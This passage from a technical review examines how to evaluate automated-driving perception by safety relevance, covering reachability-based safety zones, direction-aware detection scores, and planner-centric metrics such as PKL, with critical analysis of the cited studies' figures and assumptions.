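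Each vehicle has two controls, its acceleration a and the angle δ of its front wheels. With d as the distance between the axles, the joint state changes at these rates:

- x changes at v_C cos ψ − v_E + y(v_E/d) tan δ_E
- y changes at v_C sin ψ − x(v_E/d) tan δ_E
- ψ changes at (v_C/d) tan δ_C − (v_E/d) tan δ_E
- v_E changes at a_E, and v_C at a_C

The terms that multiply the ego vehicle's steering by x and y arise because the axes turn with the vehicle. When it steers left, everything around it appears to swing right.

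#### The set of dangerous states

Let L be the set of states in which the two vehicles overlap. The clock runs up to zero, so t = −3 means three seconds before the end. The dangerous states at time t are

S(t) is the set of all z such that some controls u_E and u_C take the vehicles from z at time t into L at some time between t and 0.

Trying every possible pair of control sequences would take forever. Hamilton-Jacobi reachability finds the set by solving one equation for a function V(z, t), the smallest gap that the two vehicles could reach from state z in the time remaining. The gap is negative when they overlap, so S(t) consists of the states where V is below zero. At the end of the period no time remains, and V(z, 0) is simply the current gap. For earlier times,

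∂V/∂t + min{0, min over u_E and u_C of ∇V · f(z, u_E, u_C)} = 0,

where f stands for the five rates of change above and ∇V · f is how fast V changes as the vehicles move.

The computer starts at time zero, the end of the period, and works backwards in small steps. At each step, it finds the steering and acceleration of both vehicles that would shrink V fastest from each state, and lowers V by the amount it would shrink in that step. If the gap is 10 metres and the vehicles can close it at 20 m/s, V is 10 at time zero, 8 at 0.1 seconds earlier, and −2 at 0.6 seconds earlier. The zero inside the outer minimum stops V from rising again, so a state still counts as dangerous if the vehicles would collide and then separate.

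#### Reaction and braking

Topan and colleagues solve the equation twice, because the ego vehicle behaves differently before and after it starts to brake. The calculation runs backwards, so they solve the braking phase first. During this phase, the ego vehicle slows at 3.5 m/s² and may steer freely, while the other vehicle may do anything. The phase lasts v_E/3.5 seconds, or 2.9 seconds at 10 m/s. They then solve the reaction phase, which lasts half a second and in which both vehicles may do anything. Its starting values are the values of V at the moment braking begins, instead of the current gap.

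The other vehicle can speed up or slow down at no more than 4.5 m/s², and neither vehicle can turn its wheels more than 10 degrees or exceed 20 m/s.

#### Why both vehicles steer towards collision

Most safety work with Hamilton-Jacobi reachability assumes that the ego vehicle acts to avoid a collision while the other vehicle acts to cause one. Here, both are assumed to steer towards a collision, because the planner can avoid only the objects that perception reports, and the test is whether those reports are correct. The planned path may also lead towards an object for an unrelated reason, such as a turn.

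The choice also makes the zone independent of the planner. If no actions by the two vehicles could cause a collision, no planner could either, so engineers can assess the perception system without knowing which planner will use it.

The next table shows how much the assumptions change the critical gap between two cars on a single straight lane, which is the distance in metres within which the other car counts as critical. The ego vehicle travels at 10 m/s for half a second and then brakes at 3.5 m/s², except under the constant-speed rule, where it does not brake. The other car has the limits given above.

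| Rule | Car ahead, also doing 10 m/s | Stationary car facing the ego vehicle | Oncoming car doing 10 m/s |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stopping-distance circle | 20 | 20 | 20 |
| Both cars brake, an oncoming one after the same delay | 8 | 19 | 35 |
| Both keep their speed for 3.4 seconds | never | 34 | 67 |
| Reachability | 8 | 45 | 75 |

Reachability gives the longest distance for the stationary car because the car might start driving towards the ego vehicle. The same is true of every parked car that faces the ego vehicle, which is one reason the zone is not sound.

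### What the zone found on nuScenes

Topan and colleagues solved the equation on a grid of 7.2 million states in under four minutes. Looking up an object afterwards took 4.5 milliseconds. They then applied the zone to the output of a published lidar detector, which had reported 4,644 ghost vehicles on nuScenes.

| | Critical by the circle | Not critical by the circle | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Critical by reachability | 22 | 13 | 35 |
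| Not critical by reachability | 283 | 4,326 | 4,609 |
| Total | 305 | 4,339 | 4,644 |

One table cell in the paper reads 305, but it should be 283 to match the paper's totals. The paper's per-frame rates do not match the counts either, so the counts are more reliable.

Both zones exclude the great majority of ghosts, and the reachability zone excludes 283 of the 305 that the circle contains. In one example, a stationary ghost was off to one side, and the ego vehicle would have stopped before it could steer into the ghost.

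The 13 ghosts that only reachability flags matter more. They are more than a third of its 35 critical cases, and an engineer using the circle would have ignored them. One was stationary, outside the circle, and pointed straight at the ego vehicle. It is unknown whether a planner would have braked hard for any of the 13.

How a ghost is classified depends on its estimated speed and heading, which the team calculated by comparing successive frames. Because the object does not exist, these estimates can be close to arbitrary. Topan and colleagues suggest averaging V over the range of plausible states. For a zone that is meant to be complete, the lowest value would be safer, because the average can be positive even when some plausible states lead to a collision.

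### How complete is complete?

The paper argues that each of its simplifications can only enlarge the zone. Real drivers need time to steer, so a model in which the wheels turn instantly gives the vehicles extra ways to collide. Leaving out kerbs and barriers is also safe, because they only restrict movement. Considering vehicles in pairs is safe too, because a third vehicle may block a collision between the other two but gives neither of them a new way to cause one.

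These arguments are sound, but they establish completeness only within the limits on speed, steering and acceleration that the team chose. The limit of 4.5 m/s² on the other vehicle is well below what a car can do in an emergency. Mori and colleagues allow 10 m/s² in their worst case. At that rate a car ahead doing 10 m/s stops in 5 metres, whereas under the Nvidia model it needs at least 11, so a zone that covers an emergency stop would have to reach about 6 metres further forward. The 20 m/s limit on speed excludes motorways. Both limits are easy to raise, but doing so enlarges the zone.

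The experiment also covers less than the word "complete" might suggest:

- It deals only with ghost vehicles. Missed objects need a different calculation, because the ego vehicle cannot begin to react until perception finds the object. At 10 m/s, every second of delay adds 10 metres to the distance the ego vehicle needs. Pedestrians and cyclists need their own models of movement.
- It judges each frame separately. A planner may ignore a ghost that lasts for one frame, and how long an error must last to matter is a question for a later section.
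- It leaves out hidden objects. The team expects another component to report which areas the car can see to be free. A child behind a parked van is in no object list and therefore in no zone.
- It replays recordings, so nobody has checked the zone against a vehicle that reacts to the ghosts. The argument requires a planner that responds within 0.5 seconds and can brake at 3.5 m/s² or harder until it stops. Topan and colleagues left closed-loop experiments, in which the vehicle's actions change what it sees next, for future work.

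The first three gaps mostly make the test of the ghost requirement too strict or too narrow, but they would be much more serious for missed objects.

### Smaller zones for known manoeuvres

A safety zone that accounts for every possible movement of the ego vehicle is larger than necessary, because it is usually known whether the vehicle is about to change lanes or turn. *Refining Obstacle Perception Safety Zones via Maneuver-Based Decomposition* (Topan, Chen and colleagues, 2023) shrinks the zone by considering only the ego vehicle's movements that complete a given manoeuvre, while still assuming that the other vehicle may do anything. In a lane change, for example, the ego vehicle must end within 0.8 metres of the centre of the new lane.

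The difficulty is that the ego vehicle now has two goals, colliding and finishing the manoeuvre, and the best steering for one is not the best for the other. The team separated them by fixing the moment of collision:

1. For each time t, calculate the states from which the ego vehicle alone could still finish the manoeuvre in the time left.
2. Run the two-vehicle calculation backwards from t, starting only from states in which the vehicles overlap and the ego vehicle could still finish.
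3. Repeat this for every t in the period and combine the results, so that a state is in the zone if any collision time works.

The combined zone had 30.3% of the volume of the unrestricted one for a lane change and 24.0% for a 90-degree turn. Volume here means the share of all possible combinations of positions, headings and speeds. Real traffic is not spread evenly over these combinations, so the number of objects an engineer has to examine may fall by more or less than the volume does. The paper reports no count on recorded traffic.

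Recorded traffic cannot show whether the smaller zones are still complete, because it contains almost no collisions. The team ran 22,944 simulations instead, in which the ego vehicle followed a fixed path and the other vehicle tried to hit it. In the lane changes, every collision began inside the zone. In the turns, 0.2% of the trials ended in a collision that the zone had ruled out. All of these began just outside its edge, and the team blamed the coarse grid. Widening the threshold for a collision by 1.34 metres, about half a car's width, would have caught them all. (The published shares for the lane change add up to only 90%, so at least one of them is wrong.)

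The theory guarantees completeness, but the simulations are useful evidence that a computer's approximation of it needs a buffer. They show little about how real drivers behave, because the simulated vehicles followed the same equations that define the zone.

A smaller zone also depends on the ego vehicle carrying out its plan. If the vehicle abandons a lane change halfway because a cyclist appears, it makes a movement that the lane-change zone does not cover. Engineers would need to define a zone for every manoeuvre the vehicle can perform, including emergency ones, or fall back on the unrestricted zone.

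Computation also limits how detailed a manoeuvre can be. The lane change needed seven state variables and took 16 minutes to compute, and the team found it hard to go beyond seven. *Learning Reachability-Based Safety Representations for Real-Time Robot Navigation* (2026) puts the practical limit for grid methods lower, at about five or six. Each extra variable multiplies the size of the grid, so adding one with 20 possible values to the 2022 grid would increase it from 7.2 million states to 144 million.

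### Zones bound to a lane

Another way to shrink the zone is to assume that the ego vehicle stays in its lane. Lyssenko and a group at Bosch did this for missed pedestrians, which the Nvidia experiments did not cover. Their method first appeared in Lyssenko, Gladisch and colleagues (2022), *Towards Safety-Aware Pedestrian Detection in Autonomous Systems*. The ego vehicle follows the centre line of its lane on a map at constant speed, while each pedestrian may move in any way that a limit on acceleration permits. For each moment τ in the future, the method gives the set of places where the vehicle could be, R_AV(τ), and the set where the pedestrian could be, R_ped(τ). The time-to-collision is the first moment at which these sets overlap:

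TTC = min{τ : R_AV(τ) ∩ R_ped(τ) ≠ ∅}.

A pedestrian is critical if this time is below a threshold. Unlike the ordinary time-to-collision, this measure covers a pedestrian who is standing still at the kerb and might step out.

The team applied this to a pedestrian detector on Argoverse, a public driving dataset, and found potentially dangerous encounters in which the detector failed even after tracking software had processed its output. They also found that two neural networks with similar scores on ordinary metrics had significantly different numbers of critical scenarios. This directly supports choosing objects by danger before comparing detectors, although the number of critical scenarios depends on the threshold.

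The method can miss critical objects at low speed. If the ego vehicle is creeping forward, a constant-speed model gives it very few reachable places, so a pedestrian right beside it may not count as critical even though the vehicle could accelerate. Topan and colleagues avoid this problem during the reaction phase by allowing the ego vehicle to take any action.

*A Safety-Adapted Loss for Pedestrian Detection in Automated Driving* (Lyssenko, Pimplikar et al., 2024) addresses the blind spot by also considering distance. It gives each pedestrian a criticality κ between 0 and 1, with two thirds of the weight on time-to-collision and one third on distance, and uses κ to train detectors. The usual training penalty for a pedestrian to whom the network assigns probability p is proportional to −(1 − p)² log p. The paper changes the exponent from 2 to 2 − κ, which raises the penalty for critical pedestrians.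 On nuScenes, two detectors trained this way missed fewer critical pedestrians and performed no worse on the others.

The formula increases the penalty much more for some pedestrians than for others. For a fully critical pedestrian, the penalty becomes ten times larger when p = 0.9 but rises by only 11% when p = 0.1, which means the network has almost completely missed the person.

Kaul and colleagues used a simple reachability filter, without lanes, to discard errors that could not lead to a collision before measuring how dangerous the rest were. The filter kept 98% of the missed objects and 93% of the ghosts. Of the missed cars that they then rated critical on nuScenes, roughly 90% were off the ego vehicle's path, and the median distance to the side was more than 20 metres. Many of these were probably on the other side of the road or off the road.

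This result differs from Nvidia's, in which reachability kept fewer than 1% of ghosts, probably mostly because the models differ. The Nvidia zone covers only the time the ego vehicle needs to stop, which is 1.8 seconds from 16 km/h, the average speed of nuScenes vehicles. Kaul and colleagues look ahead 5 seconds at any speed and allow every object to accelerate sideways at 2 m/s². Over 5 seconds, their model lets even a parked car move 25 metres sideways, although a real one cannot move sideways at all. When they replaced the filter with one that follows a single predicted path for each vehicle, the shares fell to 2% and 1%. That filter can miss a collision caused by a change of course, so neither filter gives a good zone. They recommend adding a map.

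Wang, Li and colleagues (2024), in *Reachability-Based Confidence-Aware Probabilistic Collision Detection in Highway Driving*, also find reachability too cautious for complicated traffic and combine it with a probability for each future position. The results are more realistic, but the zone is then complete only up to a probability that somebody has to choose.

### Relevance on a motorway

Stopping is not always safe on a motorway, so Mori and colleagues define relevance differently from the Nvidia zone, which is based on the assumption that stopping is always a safe response. They consider an object irrelevant only if it cannot restrict the ego vehicle's safe actions, even in the worst case. Under this definition, vehicles behind the ego vehicle can be relevant. German traffic law forbids drivers to impede others unnecessarily, so a fast car approaching from behind can rule out a lane change.

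Mori and colleagues sort pairs of vehicles by whether each is moving towards or away from the other, and write a worst-case condition for each combination. They do not use lane positions, which they consider too unreliable. For a vehicle ahead, the condition has the same form as the RSS following distance, with more pessimistic values. The ego vehicle may accelerate towards the vehicle ahead at 10 m/s² during a 1.5-second reaction time before braking at 7 m/s², while the vehicle ahead brakes at 10 m/s². For an oncoming vehicle, RSS assumes both drivers brake, but Mori and colleagues allow for the other vehicle accelerating until the ego vehicle has stopped.

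If the ego vehicle is doing 130 km/h behind a lorry doing 80 km/h, the lorry becomes relevant at about 227 metres. Nearly half of that distance comes from assuming that the ego vehicle accelerates at 10 m/s² during the reaction time, which no ordinary car can do from 130 km/h. Without that acceleration, the distance would be 123 metres.

The team applied the conditions to 348,000 vehicle boxes from highD, a set of drone recordings of German motorways. Relevant vehicles ahead were up to about 250 metres away, and in other situations up to 400 metres away. The team compared these distances with the 250-metre sensor range of Cirrus, a lidar dataset made for motorway driving. If the estimates are right, even datasets made for motorway driving do not reach far enough.

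The 250 metres is plausible as a cautious figure, but the 400 does not show how far a perception system must see, because the drone filmed stretches of road only about 420 metres long, which capped the result. The formula also sets no top speed for a faster car behind the ego vehicle. If that car is 5 m/s faster, the ego vehicle needs 10 seconds to match its original speed at the assumed 0.5 m/s². The formula lets the other car accelerate at 10 m/s² throughout, so it gains 100 m/s and closes a gap of more than 500 metres. Almost any faster car on the filmed road would therefore be relevant. A top speed like the one in the Nvidia model would make the estimate much more useful.

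Mori and colleagues knew of no existing method for validating a rule that decides which objects are relevant, and outlined one. Engineers would train a model on recorded human driving to predict where vehicles go next, then run it once with all the surrounding objects and once with only those the rule selects. If the predictions are worse the second time, the rule has left out something that drivers respond to. Mori and colleagues had not yet tried this method. It would be a good check on ordinary driving, but a rule could pass and still leave out a vehicle that becomes dangerous only in a rare swerve, because the recordings would contain few swerves.

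## Scoring detections by what an error could cause

A perception zone selects the objects that matter, but a test must also decide whether perception reported each of them well enough. Ordinary matching is poor at this because overlap and centre distance don't depend on the direction of an error. Suppose a car 4.5 metres long is ahead of the ego vehicle, and perception reports its box half a metre too near or too far along the road. In either case, the true and reported boxes share 4 metres and together cover 5, so the IoU is 0.8 and the detection passes on KITTI. But if the box is too far away, the planner treats the nearest half metre of the car as free road.

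### The side that faces the ego vehicle

*Revisiting 3D Object Detection From an Egocentric Perspective* (Deng, Qi and colleagues, 2021) replaced overlap with two distances. The lateral distance is the object's shortest distance from a line through the ego vehicle's centre in the direction of travel. The longitudinal distance is its shortest distance from a line through the same centre at right angles to the first. The support distance error (SDE) is the larger of the errors in these two distances.

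The team, mostly from Waymo, tested both measures on recorded driving by checking for overlaps between objects and an ego vehicle enlarged by 80%. When the detector's output and the reference data both showed a collision, the mean IoU was 0.903. When only one of them did, it was 0.904, so IoU did not distinguish the two cases. The mean SDE was 11 cm in the first case and 16 cm in the second. The test somewhat favours SDE, since whether two shapes collide depends on where their edges are.

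The sign of the SDE shows whether the object appears too near or too far, but Deng and colleagues drop it by default. Their version of average precision accepts a detection only if the SDE is below 20 cm, so both half-metre shifts fail. The limit is strict for a detector that reports boxes, because a box doesn't fit a car's rounded corners. Even human-drawn boxes were off by 13 cm on average for objects 20 to 40 metres away.

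The scoring also weights each object by the inverse cube of its distance, so an object at 5 metres counts 64 times as much as one at 20 metres. With this weighting, PointPillars scores 81.7%, higher than the 80.8% of PV-RCNN, a more elaborate lidar detector. With ordinary IoU matching, PointPillars scores 72.0% and PV-RCNN 79.7%. The weights ignore speed, so a parked car beside the ego vehicle can outweigh a more distant oncoming one.

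Liao, Cheng and colleagues (2022), in *Improving the Safety of 3D Object Detectors in Autonomous Driving*, do distinguish the two directions. They require the reported box to cover the whole object as seen from the ego vehicle and to be no farther away than the object. The second condition is necessary because a large enough box can cover the object in the image even when it is too far away. The box does not have to match the back of the object.

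The team, from the car-parts supplier Denso and two German research institutions, later named the rule Uncompromising Spatial Constraints (USC) and turned it into a score. The score is the share of the object's image that the box covers, multiplied by a ratio of true to reported distance that is capped at 1. (The formula printed in their 2026 paper has a maximum where the cap needs a minimum.) If the rear of the car in the example is 20 metres away, the shift towards the ego vehicle scores 1 and the shift away scores about 0.93. At 5 metres, the shift away scores 0.75.

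A detector could satisfy this rule by placing every box just in front of the ego vehicle, which would then never move. Liao and colleagues acknowledge this and keep accuracy scores alongside the rule. The rule also ignores the object's class, so the Tempe crash counts against it as it did against the obstacle requirement. Finally, the rule is applied to each frame separately. If a box is 2 metres too close in one frame and half a metre too close half a second later, both frames pass, but the car ahead seems to be travelling 3 m/s faster than it is.

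USC cannot separate two boxes that both satisfy it, so in *EC-IoU* (Liao, Cheng and colleagues, 2024) the team modified IoU to give more weight to the near parts of an object. The weight of each point is

(distance to the object's centre / distance to the point)^α,

where a larger α favours the near side more. If the car's centre is 10 metres away, the shift towards the ego vehicle scores about 0.84 with α = 2 and the shift away about 0.76. With α = 4 the scores are 0.87 and 0.71. EC-IoU puts the two errors in the right order, but both would still pass a limit of 0.7.

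### What counts as a hit

USC applies only to detections that the test has paired with a real object, so the pairing rule can hide errors that USC should catch. *Checklist to Define the Identification of TP, FP, and FN Object Detections* (Hoss, 2023) gives the example of a truck whose rear end is the only part detected. Suppose the truck is 12 metres long and the reported box covers the last 3. The IoU is 0.25 and the centres are 4.5 metres apart, so the detection fails even the loosest nuScenes limit. The test records a false negative and a false positive, although the planner receives the exact position of the truck's rear. Matching by SDE would count the detection as a true positive.

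Hoss's checklist covers the decisions that a tester should write down, without prescribing any of them:

- **What is in the test:** where the reference sensors can see, what other objects hide, how annotators label, and which areas do not count. Leaving out everyone far from the road is risky, because a pedestrian there may be running towards it.
- **How objects match:** the measure of closeness and its limit, the error from converting between coordinate systems, and whether one detection may match several objects. A tester also needs a rule for a pedestrian whose true position is inside the test area and whose reported position is outside.
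- **Time:** how to align the two recordings, whether a match lasts for one frame or a whole track, whether a single missed frame counts, and whether computing time does.
- **Uncertainty:** how confident a detection must be, and what to do where the sensors work only some of the time.

The nuScenes tracking test compares each object list with the scene at the moment the sensors recorded it, however long the software took to produce the list. The test therefore ignores computing delays, although an ego vehicle travelling at 30 m/s moves 6 metres during a delay of 0.2 seconds.

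Hoss filled in the checklist for nuScenes and for his own earlier test, which used a drone as the reference. He marked several entries for the earlier test "Not published", including the one on confidence limits. A reader of that earlier paper could not have worked out exactly what counted as a hit. The checklist makes tests comparable, but it does not identify the errors that lead to crashes. Hoss leaves identifying them to further research.

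### Nine detectors under a safety score

*Safety-Aligned 3D Object Detection* (Liao, Cheng and colleagues, April 2026) applies USC and EC-IoU on a larger scale. The team ran nine published detectors on nuScenes: four that use cameras, four that use lidar and one that uses both. They averaged the USC score over matched detections and classes, then averaged the result with NDS to get a combined score, NDS-USC.

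The evidence for NDS-USC comes from the team's earlier simulations, in which they compared detectors' scores with how often the simulated vehicle crashed. The correlation with the crash rate was 0.70 for mAP, 0.81 for NDS and 0.93 for NDS-USC. This is better support than most safety scores have, although the paper gives no margin of error for the differences between these correlations.

Camera detectors trail lidar detectors by less under USC than under ordinary measures, because USC tolerates boxes that are too large or too near. PGD, a camera detector, and BEVFusion, which comes in a lidar and a combined version, score well on the ordinary measures but less well on USC. The ranking can also change, as in the team's own training runs, where the camera detector PETR led PGD by more than three points on NDS but trailed it by 64.1 to 64.2 on NDS-USC.

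The team then trained PGD and PETR for six more rounds, either with their original training objective or with one based on EC-IoU. The EC-IoU versions placed boxes closer to the ego vehicle. With the stronger weighting (α = 4), NDS-USC rose from 64.2 to 65.4 for PGD and from 64.1 to 64.8 for PETR, and mAP and NDS rose too. The gains are small, and the paper gives averages of three runs without their spread. But the results suggest that a detector can become safer in this sense without losing accuracy, as the 2024 paper had found on KITTI.

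#### Adding roadside sensors

The study also covers an intersection near Munich where roadside cameras and lidar share data with the vehicle. The team counted only objects visible from the vehicle and scored the same detections with both IoU and EC-IoU. The table gives mean average precision in percent.

| Sensors | Vehicle alone, IoU | With roadside, IoU | Vehicle alone, EC-IoU | With roadside, EC-IoU |
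|---|---|---|---|---|
| Camera | 28.6 | 54.1 | 31.0 | 43.3 |
| Lidar | 57.0 | 67.5 | 55.1 | 55.8 |
| Both | 61.9 | 71.1 | 60.9 | 68.4 |

Roadside data always helps, but for lidar the benefit shrinks from 10.5 points under IoU to 0.7 under EC-IoU. The shared data tended to place boxes slightly too far from the vehicle, an error that IoU barely penalizes. This is probably the study's most useful result, since a city that judged its roadside lidar by IoU would overestimate how much it improves the vehicle's safety.

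The team also estimated how many crashes roadside sensors could prevent. They started from 10.95 crashes a year at a typical intersection, assumed that automated vehicles would halve this to 5.48, and calculated that roadside sensors would prevent another 2.81. To get the last figure, they multiplied the 7.5-point gain in the bottom row by 0.8 × √5.48 / 5, where 0.8 is an assumed correlation and 5 an assumed spread in detector scores. But √5.48 is the random variation in yearly crash counts at one intersection, which has nothing to do with perception. For an intersection with one crash a year, the formula predicts that roadside sensors would prevent 1.2, more than occur. The team acknowledges making strong assumptions, but the estimate should carry no weight.

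#### Collisions in an end-to-end system

SparseDrive is an end-to-end system, in which perception and planning are trained together. Adding EC-IoU to its training objective reduced the collision rate on nuScenes, averaged over ten training runs of each version, from 0.111% to 0.086% with α = 2 and to 0.078% with α = 4, the latter a drop of 30%. NDS fell from 52.4 to 51.5 and tracking became slightly worse, so the version with the best detection score had the highest collision rate.

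The collisions are rare, though. If the rates cover all 6,019 validation keyframes, about seven plans collided before the change and about five after it. The recordings are also fixed, so other road users never react to the plan. The result is encouraging, but the paper does not report how much the rate varied between runs.

### Combining everything into one number

Volk and colleagues went beyond matching and combined accuracy, danger and delay in a single score S between 0 and 1. They begin with ordinary scores for detection and tracking. The detection score is the average of the mean IoU of the matches and one minus the ratio of misses and false detections to real objects. The tracking score also counts swapped identities and replaces IoU with a position score, which is 1 for errors below 0.8 metres and 0 for errors above 2.5 metres. The weights of the two scores add up to 1. The team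 used 0.5 for each, or 1 for detection and 0 for tracking when a detector had no tracking.

Several factors then reduce the result:

- **Box quality:** the IoU of each detection falls if the box covers the object badly, especially if the object is near.
- **Missed critical objects:** the worst miss multiplies the score by 0.9 if a collision would have almost no effect, 0.75 for a risk of minor injury, 0.5 for serious injury and 0 for a likely death. The RSS distances determine which objects are critical.
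- **Delay:** the factor is 1 if perception finds an object within 0.1 seconds of its becoming critical, and 0 if it takes as long as the ego vehicle needs to brake to a stop.

In the KITTI scene with the raised speeds, a detector found five of nine objects and reported no false positives. Its precision was 100% and its recall 56%, but it missed a cyclist in the ego vehicle's path, so S was 0.

The team also compared S with mAP for three image detectors, on KITTI and in virtual scenes.

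| Detector | KITTI: mAP | KITTI: S | Motorway: mAP | Motorway: S | Rural road: mAP | Rural road: S |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| YOLOv3 | 0.51 | 0.48 | 0.21 | 0.14 | 0.60 | 0.78 |
| Faster-RCNN | 0.64 | 0.46 | 0.09 | 0.11 | 0.30 | 0.52 |
| RRC | 0.69 | 0.69 | 0.04 | 0.19 | 0.14 | 0.79 |

RRC has the worst mAP on the motorway but the best S, which the team attributes to its finding the most critical objects. Its S of 0.79 on the rural scene is harder to accept, because its recall there was 14%. That scene has only two objects, one of them distant and harmless. If both were present throughout, RRC found the nearer one in at most 28% of frames. The score may be fair if those were the frames in which the object was close, but S does not show whether they were.

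Part of the same Tübingen group proposed a successor. Gamerdinger, Teufel and colleagues (December 2025), in *EPSM*, dropped tracking, because it depends on detection, and added the detection of lanes. The object term gives each object a criticality C from 0 to 1, based on the time to a collision or near miss, and a severity I, based on statistical models of real crashes. Pedestrians within about 5 metres always have C = 1. The score is

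S_obj = 1 − (16w₀ + 4w₁ + the other w) / (16c₀ + 4c₁ + the other c),

where w is C × I for a missed object and c is its criticality. The worst miss therefore counts 16 times and the second worst 4 times.

The lane term depends on how far ahead the system detects the lane, how far the detected centre line strays sideways, and how fast an oncoming vehicle would hit a car that followed that line. The overall score combines the object and lane terms, leaning heavily towards the worse one. For example, an object score of 0.04 with a perfect lane score gives 0.16. A last adjustment lowers the result if a missed object is inside a badly detected lane, and raises it slightly if the lane is well detected and the missed object is in the next lane, although a vehicle there can swerve into the ego vehicle's path.

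The team tested EPSM on 4,995 frames from DeepAccident, a set of simulated crashes, using a statistical model to generate plausible errors instead of running real detectors. The F1 score, which combines precision and recall, averaged 0.974, while the object term averaged 0.697, the lane term 0.542 and the final score 0.552. In one scene, the simulated detections missed a car approaching from the left. Over 28 frames the object score fell from 0.74 to 0.04, while F1 stayed between 0.76 and 0.93. This shows that the score reacts to a dangerous miss, as intended, but the experiment did not test whether a lower score means more crashes.

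### Is 0.5 good or bad?

The main objection to such scores is that people choose the weights by hand, and that no value means "safe enough". Both teams divide the scale into five labeled bands, but Volk and colleagues call a score between 0.4 and 0.6 "good", while Gamerdinger and colleagues call the same band "bad", without any new evidence about crashes. Under Volk and colleagues' labels, a lidar system that scored 0.47 on KITTI counts as good, even though it missed half the objects and half of its detections were of objects that weren't there.

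The severity scale has a similar problem. With speeds in km/h, EPSM's injury model gives a 40-year-old pedestrian hit at 30 km/h a 34% chance of death or serious injury. EPSM treats any chance below 50% as harmless to the pedestrian, so I is 0.27. If this pedestrian is the only critical object and perception misses them, the object score is 0.73, which falls in the band labelled "good, low risk of bodywork damage".

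Both teams reply that the score cannot guarantee a vehicle's safety and is meant for comparing perception systems. This reply has some merit, because average precision also has weights, even if they are all equal, and explicit weights are at least open to criticism. A safety score is probably better than mAP for choosing between two versions of a detector. The reply would be stronger if the detectors kept the same order under other reasonable weights. Volk and colleagues do not show this for the weights on danger, and the EPSM experiment had only one perception system, so it produced no ranking. Nobody can use either score to approve a vehicle without first establishing what crash rate a given value implies.

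### How far detection stays reliable in rain

A measure in metres avoids part of this problem, because engineers can compare it with a stopping distance. In *Perception Characteristics Distance*, Jiang, Shi and colleagues (2025) define the PCD as the greatest distance at which a detection's quality, its IoU multiplied by the detector's confidence, has a probability above p of exceeding a threshold y. They fit a smooth curve to the average quality at each distance and estimate how much quality scatters around the curve. They then average the PCD over many values of y and p to get an overall figure, the aPCD.

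The Virginia Tech team drove a car towards a parked red sedan and a dummy pedestrian on a test track with artificial rain. They ran published detectors on the images without further training. These are the aPCD values for the sedan, in metres.

| Detector | Clear day | Rain, day | Rain, night | Rain, night, streetlights |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Deformable DETR | 104.9 | 57.2 | 3.8 | 4.8 |
| Grounding DINO | 92.7 | 86.6 | 29.6 | 34.3 |
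| DyHead | 71.0 | 66.0 | 21.5 | 37.1 |
| YOLOX | 73.1 | 52.4 | 23.8 | 32.2 |
| GLIP | 60.2 | 42.6 | 37.3 | 34.3 |

The best detector on a clear day is by far the worst on a rainy night. The team recorded no clear nights, so the effects of rain and darkness cannot be separated. For the dummy pedestrian, the best figure on a clear day was 27 metres, well short of the 50 metres in the pedestrian crossing requirement, though the figure is an average over many thresholds and so not directly comparable. GLIP did better on the dummy in daytime rain (35 metres) than on a clear day (27 metres), which suggests that results from a single dummy are noisy.

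In 11 of the 16 experiments, aPCD broadly agreed with ordinary scores. On a rainy night, though, DyHead had the best average precision for the sedan, while its aPCD was 22 metres, compared with 37 metres for GLIP.

The definition has two weaknesses as a safety measure. It takes the farthest distance at which detection is reliable, so a detector that fails at 40 metres but recovers at 60 is scored at 60. It can also score an erratic detector higher than a steady one. Suppose the average quality at some distance is 0.4 and y is 0.5. Quality exceeds y 16% of the time if its standard deviation is 0.1, and 37% of the time if it is 0.3. If p is 0.3, only the more erratic detector counts as reliable at that distance. Jiang and colleagues recommend values of p between 0.1 and 0.3 for emergency braking, to detect people early. A safety requirement would need p well above 0.5, where more variation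 in quality shortens the distance.

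## Measuring perception errors by their effect on the planner

The harm a perception error causes depends on the software that receives it. The wrong labels in the Tempe crash would have done much less harm if Uber's software had kept the woman's tracking history. Scores based on overlap or distance cannot measure this difference, so several research groups have included a planner in the measurement.

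### Running a planner twice

Philion, Kar and Fidler (2020), in *Learning to Evaluate Perception Models Using Planner-Centric Metrics*, introduced the best-known score of this kind, planning KL-divergence (PKL). It takes four steps:

1. Train a neural network to predict where a car will be over about the next four seconds, given a map and the objects around the car during the past two seconds. The team used 1.2 million recorded paths of cars in nuScenes.
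2. Run the network on the reference objects. For each future moment, it gives every 30 cm square around the car a probability.
3. Run it again on the objects that the detector reported.
4. Measure how far the second set of probabilities is from the first.

The measure in step 4 is the KL divergence, a standard way to compare two probability distributions, added up over the future moments t and the squares x:

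PKL = Σ_t Σ_x P_t(x) × log[P_t(x) / Q_t(x)],

where P comes from the reference objects and Q from the detected ones. A perfect detector scores 0, and higher scores are worse.

For example, suppose the car can only drive on or stop, and the network assigns these probabilities of 90% and 10% when given the reference objects. A ghost beside the road that changes the probabilities to 80% and 20% adds 0.04 to the score at that moment, while a ghost in the lane that changes them to 10% and 90% adds 1.76.

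PKL has no built-in weighting for distance or speed, but deleting vehicles from the reference list raised it most for near and fast-moving ones, while NDS stayed roughly the same. The error that PKL rated worst in the output of MEGVII, a lidar detector, was a false detection directly in front of the ego vehicle. It made the truck ahead appear to be reversing, so the planning network predicted a stop.

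To compare the metrics with human judgment, the team showed online workers two-second clips of the same scene with two different sets of simulated detection errors and asked which set was more dangerous. The team chose clips on which PKL and NDS disagreed. Over 75 scenes and 730 responses, the workers agreed with PKL 79% of the time and with NDS 21%.

This is decent evidence that PKL matches common sense better than NDS does, but because of how the clips were chosen, it cannot show how often the two disagree on real detectors. NDS was also at a disadvantage because it is meant for whole datasets and the team had to adapt it to short clips. Some workers' comments, such as one that the car "runs into an object", suggested that they had not understood the task.

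### How the nuScenes rankings changed

*The efficacy of Neural Planning Metrics* (Guo, Caesar et al., 2020) rescored every entry in the nuScenes detection challenge with PKL. Over all entries, the PKL and mAP rankings had a correlation of 0.93, where 1 means the same order. Among entries with an mAP above 0.45, it was only 0.47. The two metrics therefore identify the same detectors as poor but rank the best ones considerably differently.

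Their results by weather and time of day are harder to interpret. Lower is better for PKL and higher is better for mAP.

| Detector | All: PKL | All: mAP | Rain: PKL | Rain: mAP | Night: PKL | Night: mAP |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Noah (lidar) | 0.65 | 0.65 | 0.98 | 0.56 | 0.25 | 0.39 |
| MEGVII (lidar) | 0.77 | 0.53 | 1.12 | 0.42 | 0.30 | 0.37 |
| MonoDIS (camera) | 1.79 | 0.30 | 2.52 | 0.28 | 1.22 | 0.08 |

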